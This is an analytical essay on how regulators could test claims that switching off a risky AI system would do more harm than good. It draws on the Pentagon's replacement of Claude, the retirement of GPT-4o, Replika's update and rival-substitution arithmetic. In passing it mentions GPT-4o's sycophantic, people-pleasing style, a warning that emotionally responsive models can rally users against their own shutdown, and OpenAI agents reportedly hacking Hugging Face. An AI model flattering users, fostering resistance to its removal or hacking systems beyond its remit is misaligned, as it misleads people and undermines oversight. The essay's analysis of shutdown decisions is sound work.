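Banks already have to take most of these steps. Under rules that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority brought into force in March 2022, British banks and insurers must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. Each service must be something a customer receives, such as the ability to make a payment, rather than an internal computer system. Firms had until March 31, 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. They must plan as if the disruption has already happened, even if they think it is unlikely.

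The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025. Article 28 requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Firms must identify alternatives, plan how they would move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan. Their contracts must also oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

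The British rules cover how long customers can wait, and DORA's exit plans cover how a firm would leave its supplier. A regulator judging an AI system needs to know both, but neither set of rules fits the case perfectly. A transition period helps if a supplier raises its prices or goes into decline, but not if a government orders the supplier to stop within 90 minutes. A bank can also satisfy DORA by naming another AI company as its alternative, but that plan would fail if the same fault affected both companies' models.

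Still, these rules give the regulator a written tolerance and a tested plan that the bank prepared before the dispute, when it had no particular model to defend. A hospital group or an army could prepare the same documents.

### A hospital with a four-hour limit

Suppose the hospital group in the opening example receives 40 referrals an hour, day and night, and its AI tool sorts them by urgency. (All the numbers here are invented.) The group decides that no referral should wait more than four hours, because some describe patients who need treatment the same day. If the tool stops, the group needs two hours to call in nurses, who can together sort 24 referrals an hour by hand, or 60% of the normal load.

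The fallback can't keep waits within four hours, even though the nurses start after two, because referrals arrive faster than they can handle them. Eighty referrals are waiting when the nurses start, and the backlog then grows by 16 an hour. If the nurses take referrals in order, one that arrives *t* hours after the failure has 40*t* ahead of it. The nurses reach it 2 + 40*t*/24 hours after the failure, so it has waited 2 + 2*t*/3 hours. That wait is exactly four hours when *t* = 3 and longer for every later referral, so the group breaches its limit seven hours after the tool stops. A referral that arrives at the end of the first day will wait 18 hours.

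A four-hour drill would miss this. When it ended, no referral would yet have waited three hours, so managers could report a success with 112 referrals still in the pile. The drill needs to last longer than seven hours, or someone has to count the pile and project how it will grow.

To stay within its limit for a full day, the group needs about 92% of normal capacity, or 37 referrals an hour. If each nurse sorts four an hour, the group needs ten nurses on every shift, and it has six. So its claim that it can't work without the tool means that it is four trained nurses short on each shift. If it can find and train them in three weeks, it has a case for keeping the tool that long, and the regulator can check each week how many nurses have started.

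Other measures would shorten that. With two hours' notice, the nurses could start as the tool stops, and the first breach would come after ten hours instead of seven. The nurses could also skim each new referral for obvious emergencies, though the group would have to find out how often skimming misses one. If an older model sorts referrals accurately enough, the group may not depend on the newer one. It would then need the extra nurses only if the regulator wanted to stop both models.

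### Evidence from interruptions

An interruption is better evidence than a forecast because it tests the whole organisation, including the parts nobody thought to list. At the end of March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered limits on ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered.

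That looks like strong dependence followed by quick adaptation, but part of the adaptation was regaining access to ChatGPT, as the economists also found a jump in the use of tools for evading internet blocks. By contrast, their later study of more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

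The block did affect people's work, but the direction of the effect varied between groups. The studies measured individual programmers, and few of their employers could have built much around ChatGPT by then. A drop in the amount of code written is also very different from a patient going untreated. A hospital that wants to use an outage as evidence should record how many referrals it sorted, how long they waited and what happened to the urgent ones, then compare those figures with an ordinary day. Even so, a two-hour outage is weak evidence of what would happen in a two-week suspension, as the growing pile of referrals showed.

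### The Pentagon and Claude

The claim has had a much longer test at the US Department of Defense. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the department in the summer of 2025, and Claude was the first AI model on its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Claude also became part of the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. Analysts used it to search and summarise reports and to help identify possible targets.

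In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether the operation had involved its AI. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Pentagon officials took it as a hint that the company might cut them off. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the realisation that they had no alternative supplier as a "whoa moment" for the leadership. Michael treated the department's dependence on Claude as a reason to reduce it, whereas an operator defending a risky system would use the same dependence to argue for changing nothing.

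The two sides were also arguing about the contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". During the dispute, an official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. The Defense One article *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the military might need three months or longer to get a tool that powerful back on its classified networks.

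On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the U.S. military kept using Claude in the war.

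#### The exemption test

In a memo dated March 6, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and gave contractors the same time to stop using them in work for the department. Only Davies could grant an exemption. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, she would consider one only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and only "where no viable alternative exists". Applicants also had to submit a comprehensive plan for mitigating the risk.

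This is close to the four-premise argument. The applicant has to show that the function is essential and has no replacement, and then deal with the risk. The published wording doesn't define "viable", so it's unclear whether an alternative that takes three months to install, or does the job half as well, would count. Setting an impact tolerance for each activity would have resolved this.

*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Davies also told officials to prioritise removing Claude from systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. That priority makes sense if the main fear is that a supplier could tamper with the model, because tampering would do the most damage in those systems. Someone who mainly feared losing a working tool would have started with the least important systems, to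 learn from any mistakes made there.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". Neither CBS News nor Alper reported that Davies had granted any. The department instead gained time by extending the deadline for everyone.

#### Estimates and deadlines

Estimates of how long switching would take varied widely, partly because they covered different tasks. A technician can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off Claude in the Iran operations, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official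 Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying replacement systems would take 12 to 18 months, at least according to the version of *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns* on the website of Fine Day Radio, a local station.

*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that staff and contractors thought Claude was better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. Any switching time measured under those conditions includes some delay caused by reluctance, and an assessor who asks such users how long they need will probably get a high figure.

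Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27, and Davies's 180 days ran to September 2. On April 2 she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the count, moving the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). It no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A federal judge had blocked the designation a week earlier, which may explain the change, but the department hasn't given a reason.

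Much of the time then went on paperwork. The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified contractors on July 9, when 98 of the 180 days had passed, although some had heard earlier. Contractors also had trouble finding out where they used Claude, because one company's software often contains another's. An organisation that keeps no list of the products that call a model will take longer to switch, because it has to compile that list first.

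#### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts over two designations made under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on March 26. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported. On August 27 she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that officials had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

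The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on September 25. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the sense the law requires, by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

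The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes than Anthropic allowed, and the courts were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier that set limits. The case is useful evidence about dependence. It would be misleading as evidence about the risk of leaving a model on, because nothing in it established that Claude was dangerous in the way testers had suggested Fable 5 was.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a system-by-system review of Claude's uses, which would have tested dependence on Claude but caused delay, expense and uncertainty. Hegseth had announced the ban four days before he formally found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that he had decided first and supplied the reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National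 Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one.

#### Before and after September 29

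On September 10, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. He said it had moved all the Maven work "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On October 5 an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, and the department gave MeriTalk the same statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline). Both accounts could be partly true if the department had moved Maven's main functions off Claude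 while some users kept access to it. If the BBC's sources are right, though, Michael overstated how complete the change was.

On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and models that anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar has an interest in saying the switch went smoothly, because Palantir sells the platform and he credits its growth to customers' ability to switch models. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude, but he had an interest in the success of his own policy. Nobody has published figures comparing the speed or accuracy of the work before and after the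 switch.

The change took 220 days, or a little over seven months, from the order of February 27 to the statement of October 5. The officials and sources who said in February that the military couldn't replace Claude quickly were right. But replacement was possible, and it took less time than Saunders's 12 to 18 months, at least for the department as a whole. If the Pentagon had argued for keeping Claude on these grounds, it would have had a case for several months of continued operation with a fixed end date.

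However, the military kept Claude running while it installed the replacements, so nobody learned what would have happened if Claude had been shut off on February 28, the first day of the war. A regulator facing an urgent danger would need to know that, and only a drill could have shown it. The replacements also may not do everything Claude did. The former officials' brief mentions the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos for cybersecurity. That interest alone doesn't show dependence, but it is a reason to check whether other models perform less well at cybersecurity.

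### How dependence grows

The Pentagon replaced one AI supplier with others. It didn't try to do without AI, which would be far harder by Sankar's figures. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 person-hours to four.

If those figures are roughly right, the military couldn't return to the old method at the same pace without far more planners, but it could plan fewer strikes, as it used to. Weizenbaum's point applies here. If the essential function is "plan 1,000 strikes a day", the military depends on AI almost by definition, because hardly anyone could do that before. If it is "plan the strikes that this operation needs", whether the military depends on AI will vary with the operation. An assessor should ask how large the job was before the AI system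 arrived, and who decided that it had to grow.

Skills also fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports a study of doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced the tool, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it appeared within a few months of the clinics adopting the tool.

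The hospital group's figures show how such a loss weakens a fallback. Suppose two of its six nurses on each shift leave, and it doesn't replace them because the tool is working well. The remaining four can sort 16 referrals an hour. If the tool then failed, referrals arriving more than 80 minutes after the failure would wait over four hours. With six nurses, waits would not reach that length until three hours after the failure. The group's claim to depend on the tool has become stronger because it let its own fallback decay, though neither the tool nor the number of patients has changed. A regulator who accepts that claim without conditions gives every other hospital a reason to save money on nurses in the same way.

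The loss of alternatives is harder to notice than the loss of skills. A competitor's contract expires, or an engineer writes instructions that work with only one model. Users may also grow attached to a particular system and become more reluctant to change. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, and has since insisted on several. Having several protects the department if one supplier fails or withdraws, but protects it less against a fault that all the models share. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure.

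An organisation can keep its dependence on AI reversible by maintaining a current list of where it uses each model, giving a second supplier some of the real work, and having people still do part of the job without AI. These measures cost money while the main system is working, so managers will want to cut them. A hospital group that sorts referrals by hand for one day each month will have longer waits that day, but it will also learn how many of its nurses can still do the job.

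## Testing the claim that users would be harmed

An operator who says that stopping an AI system would harm its users could mean that they would lose something useful, that they would be distressed, or that some of them would be in danger. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to prove one and then argue as if you had proved another.

Usefulness is the simplest to test. An assessor can give the same tasks to the old model and its replacement, then ask users to judge the results without knowing which model produced them. To test for distress, an assessor needs to measure the same people before and after they lose access, compare them with people who kept it, and follow them for long enough to tell brief distress from lasting distress. To test for danger, an assessor has to count events such as self-harm or hospital admissions and estimate how many would have happened anyway.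 The assessor should also identify who is at risk, because protecting a few hundred people may not require keeping a service open for millions.

### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model *sycophantic*, or too flattering and agreeable. On August 7 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

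OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. But subscribers who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, whichever model the user had picked.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the decision on January 29. It said that newer models now had controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be a lot of people, since 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for subscribers, so if its total included free users, the share among those who could choose the model was higher. The figure also doesn't measure how much the people who still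 used GPT-4o would miss it.

Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. But on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that corresponded to the one in ChatGPT, and Wu notes that the newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already begun building their own substitutes.

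OpenAI didn't cite danger as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. It had earlier listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. An employee who posts as Roon had also called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoped it would die soon. But OpenAI never had to defend keeping the model running against a formal finding of risk. The case is therefore better evidence about what users lose than about how to weigh that loss against a danger.

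### What the protesters wanted

Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025. The posts came from only 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for practical work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow".

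Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% contained a demand for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% for access to GPT-4o, and 12% for a fairer transition, with more notice or a better replacement.

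Almost everyone in these samples had joined a campaign to keep the model, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general. Wu's sorting is also provisional. So far one person has checked how the reasons were sorted in 200 posts, but not the rest of the sorting, and agreed moderately well with the AI models.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, suggests that the protest was grief over the replacement of a companion rather than a rational assessment of lost abilities. Wu's figures suggest that many people also objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a collective protest, but the study can show only that talk of lost choice and talk of rights tended to appear together.

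If Wu and Lai are right, OpenAI could have addressed many of the complaints with an explanation and a longer transition, without keeping GPT-4o indefinitely. The grief is harder to assess, because neither measured users' health. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning." That is evidence of distress, but a regulator can't tell from it how the user was a month later.

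### Replika's 2023 update

Researchers have better data on Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexual content through the app. The company, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. After the change, companions responded to these users' advances with "let's change the subject". On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the old version.

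*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 of 3,072) to 0.65% (63 of 9,721). Reddit's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

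The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the season and routine complaints about updates probably don't explain the anger. They didn't report the same comparisons for the mental health posts. People who were already struggling had a new reason to write about it, so a fivefold rise in the share of such posts doesn't mean that five times as many users were ill. The 63 posts came from a user base of about 2.5 million.

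*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this rise alongside a claim of "first causal evidence" that changes to an app can damage mental health. But De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data can't establish cause. Their causal evidence comes from experiments, including one in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold had an average mourning score of 51, against 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. The average was 39 for those who imagined the cold update but were also offered the old companion back. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the imagined update caused the difference in their answers. The experiment didn't test how people would feel after a real loss, or whether any would become ill.

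A regulator would find that remedy difficult to copy, because it considers the old version dangerous. The Replika case also suggests that measures milder than a shutdown can still harm users, since Luka removed only one feature and kept the app running. In another experiment, even an improvement raised mourning scores from 14 to 40 when it let the companion be in love with more than 600 other users at the same time.

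Ordinary updates have similar effects. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes "post-update blues", lasting from a few hours to a couple of months, among Replika users who felt that a new model had changed their companion's personality. An operator that regularly causes this distress with its own updates can't very convincingly call it intolerable when a regulator causes it.

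### How attachment forms

Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, summarises two studies of how people become attached to AI. One surveyed 301 American adults at a single point in time. Kim says that practical use came before emotional closeness, but this kind of survey can't establish the order, because people who already felt close to an AI system might have used it more. The other study followed 234 university students in Singapore and found that habitual use predicted growing attachment, which developed faster in students who thought of the AI as humanlike. This is better evidence about the order, but something else, such as loneliness, could have increased both use and attachment.

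Kim concludes that repeated use appears to leave people less able to tolerate a system's absence. That may be right, but neither of the two studies, as Kim describes them, involved taking the AI away from anyone. A stronger test would randomly assign willing adults to stop using a system for a few weeks and compare them with others who kept using it. Even that test would miss the most vulnerable people, because no ethics board would let them take part.

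Other research gives operators some idea of who might need support. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compared 168 people's answers to an attachment survey with their ChatGPT histories, and found more dependence among those who were anxious about relationships. But Kasturiratna and Hartanto, who developed a questionnaire to measure attachment to AI, found that stronger attachment goes with higher life satisfaction. Both findings are correlations, and being attached to a chatbot isn't by itself a sign that someone is ill or in danger.

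### Notice, tapering and help

If an operator shows that a sudden shutdown would endanger some users, that supports warning them, reducing their use gradually and helping those who struggle. To justify leaving the system on indefinitely, the operator would also have to show that losing it would be just as dangerous however slowly it happened and whatever help people had.

Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, announced on October 29, 2025, for example, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children. Until the cutoff, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit, according to Fortune (2025). Adults kept their access, and the company said it was working on other activities for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with the characters. A spokesperson told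 KQED that by mid-November the company had also given teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources (*AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*).

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that some suicidal behaviour had been associated with the abrupt loss of a chatbot. She still welcomed the ban, but asked California's health department to warn parents to watch their children in the weeks afterwards. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, thought the time limits were better than stopping all at once, but wanted a slower phase-out and more help for distressed children to reach clinicians. Neither used the danger of sudden loss to argue that children should keep the chatbots.

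A slower phase-out gives children more time with a product that the company has decided they shouldn't have. At two hours a day, a teenager could have used it for up to 54 hours between the announcement and the deadline, or less as the limit fell. The plan also relied on the company knowing who was under 18, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about how it would check. A teenager wrongly classified as an adult keeps access to the chatbot and doesn't get the help.

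There is limited evidence that tapering works. De Freitas and colleagues tested an offer to restore the old companion, but not advance notice or a gradual reduction. OpenAI removed GPT-4o abruptly in August 2025 and gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the second removal. This doesn't show that notice is useless, because by 2026 the protesters had organised and expected OpenAI not to reverse its decision again. But operators shouldn't assume that two weeks' notice is enough to deal with the distress.

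*Alignment Is Not Enough* argues that companies should have support ready before they alter a companion's personality, and should monitor vulnerable users for emotional dependence. Letting users keep a record of their conversations might also help some of them. Lai describes earlier research on users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, and others grieved as if it had died.

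OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that organisations can turn on certain older models for a limited transition period while they adapt or finish projects. An individual who talks to a model every night could reasonably ask for something similar.

How long a taper can last depends on who bears the risk in the meantime. With Character.AI, the taper protected the same teenagers whom the chatbots might harm, so the company could try to choose the safest overall pace for them. In the opening example, the risk falls on firms that criminals might attack with the model's help, and those firms gain nothing from a gradual phase-out. The company might still be able to keep a plain conversation service open for attached users while removing the model's ability to write code or operate other software. If criminals could get around that restriction, the company would have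 to stop the model first and offer users help afterwards.

### When the attachment is part of the risk

Sometimes the quality that makes users want to keep a system also makes it risky. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a complacent, people-pleasing style. A model that flatters people will probably win more loyalty than one that disagrees with them, whether or not it is better for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety concern.

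A case in KQED's report shows how hard it can be to separate the danger of losing a chatbot from the danger of using one. A 14-year-old boy in Florida fell in love with a Character.AI chatbot and spent days on end confiding in it. He became despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and after his death she interpreted his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. Someone could cite his case as evidence of either danger. Both may be real, but a single case can't show how much each contributed.

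If people become attached to a system by using it, keeping it running increases the number of people an eventual shutdown would hurt. Suppose 10,000 people are strongly attached to a companion app and another 1,000 become attached each month. If a regulator delays a shutdown for a year to spare the first 10,000, the shutdown will then hurt 22,000. Closing the app to new users immediately would slow this growth without taking anything away from people who are already attached.

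Assessors risk dismissing users too quickly. Adults may value a relationship with a chatbot for good reasons, and in Wu's sample, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted, deluded or fake. An assessor can take users' loss seriously and still ask whether they would describe the system the same way after some time without it. Public protest is a poor guide to the answer, because people who stop missing a model have little reason to post about it.

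Protest can also undo a shutdown. Kim uses the term "reactivation resistance" for people's ability to keep a system off once they are able to stop it. OpenAI reversed its first removal of GPT-4o within days, but it hadn't removed the model for safety reasons, so the reversal was a reasonable commercial decision. A company that had withdrawn a dangerous model would face the same pressure with much more at stake. It could resist more easily if it had decided beforehand what evidence would justify turning the model back on.

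### The system's own interests

Some people argue that a shutdown could also harm the AI system itself. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists potential risks to model welfare among the downsides of retiring models, along with drawbacks for users and researchers. If models have interests, an operator could cite harm to the system as another reason to keep a risky one running.

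It is very uncertain whether language models have interests. When Anthropic announced its policy on retired models, a sceptic quoted on Zvi's blog called current models a "stateless bag of floating point numbers", which companies copy and discard all the time. Someone replied in the same discussion that people with severe amnesia, who can't form new memories, are in a rather similar position. The comparison shows that a being without lasting memories could still have interests, but it gives no reason to think that a language model has any.

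A regulator can suspend a model without settling whether it has an interest in continuing to exist, because a suspension leaves the weights intact. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make them available again. It also interviews models about their retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the whole process. Switching a model off is reversible as long as someone keeps the weights. Any interest the model has in continuing to exist is therefore mainly a reason not to delete it, and little reason to keep it available to the public.

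Leaving a service on wouldn't save separate conversations, since they also end while it is running. This weakens the objection that those conversations are what matters and that the weights don't preserve them. A better objection is that a pause nobody ever ends is not very different from deletion. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, notes that Zvi was enthusiastic about the commitment but stressed that more needs to be done. The developer of a dangerous model also has to guard the stored weights against theft for as long as it keeps them.

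## Testing the claim that rivals would carry on

If the company in the opening example switches off its model, its users can sign up with a competitor the same day. The company may therefore argue that stopping would achieve nothing. That is true only if a rival would serve the same users, the rival's system is at least as dangerous, and the rival would behave the same way whether or not the company stopped.

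The claims about hospitals and attached users concerned the harm a shutdown would do. This one denies that a shutdown would do any good.

### The arithmetic

In an invented example, the company's model is expected to do 10 units of harm over the next six months. The same use of a rival's model would do 12 units, and 70% of the use would move there if the company stopped. The use that moved would do 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 units of harm, so stopping would prevent 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 units. If the rival's figure were 15, the use that moved would do 10.5 units, and stopping would add 0.5 units of harm.

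If the company's model does harm *H*, the rival's would do *R* for the same use, and a share *m* of the use would move to the rival, then stopping prevents *H* − *mR* of harm. So stopping reduces harm only if *m* is less than *H*/*R*. When *H* is 10, that threshold is 83% for a rival with an *R* of 12 and 67% for one with an *R* of 15. The company therefore has to show both that the rival is more dangerous and how much of the use would move.

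Whether stopping reduces harm depends on how much of the harmful use moves to the rival. A hospital sorting referrals adds almost nothing to the 10 units of harm. Criminals add nearly all of it, and they have no contracts or validation rules to slow their switch to a rival. If 90% of the harmful use moved to the rival at 12, it would do 10.8 units of harm there, so stopping would increase total harm even if most ordinary customers didn't switch.

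Users may also switch to something safer, such as the company's own older model. Suppose all the harmful use would do 4 units of harm on the older model and 12 on the rival's. If half of that use moves to the older model, 30% moves to the rival's, and the rest ends, the remaining harm is 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 units. Stopping therefore prevents 4.4 of the original 10 units.

### Would the users move?

According to *What if Anthropic is right*, a unilateral pause by a leading developer is "surrender", because capital, engineers and customers would go elsewhere. That may be true of a company that stops developing new models while its competitors continue. But a company that suspends one model for three weeks can keep many of its customers on its other models, and few of its engineers would resign over it.

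Large customers also switch slowly. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, while an individual user can switch in minutes. The argument that rivals would carry on is therefore weaker against a short suspension than against a withdrawal, except where the dangerous users are the ones who can switch quickly.

The claim that rivals would carry on also conflicts with the claim that customers depend on the system. A company that says 70% of its users would switch to a rival concedes that those users have a fallback. It could consistently say that criminals can switch but hospitals can't, but then it could keep serving hospitals and cut off anonymous users.

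### Is the rival's system as dangerous?

Companies know little about their rivals' precautions. OpenAI has described its pause in September 2026 as a choice made without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). According to the same article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that developers can't easily compare even *perplexity*, a basic measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If OpenAI can't tell how its rivals' precautions compare with its own, a company's unsupported claim that its rivals are worse deserves little weight.

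Products on sale are easier to compare because anyone can buy access and try the same attack, as Anthropic did with eight other models after the Amazon report. But this test doesn't show how quickly a rival would notice an attacker and close the account, which also affects how much harm the rival's model would do.

Rivals have similar problems. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reports that similar incidents have affected Anthropic and Google. This makes it plausible that leading systems are about equally dangerous, but it is not evidence that any particular rival is worse.

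If the rival really is worse, the regulator has a reason to act against the rival too. Suppose both companies' systems get the same amount of use, their harms are 10 and 12, and 70% of the use of a stopped system moves to the other. Stopping only the first company's system prevents 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 units of harm, stopping only the rival's prevents 12 − 0.7 × 10 = 5, and stopping both prevents 22 if their users have nowhere else to go. The first company's argument therefore supports stopping the rival's system first, and it justifies leaving both on only if the regulator can't act against the rival.

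Foreign rivals are the usual example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei has also put Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind American ones. So if a leading American model were suspended for six weeks, users who switched to a Chinese one would usually get a less capable model. That model might still be more dangerous if its safeguards were much weaker, and the American company would need to test whether it was.

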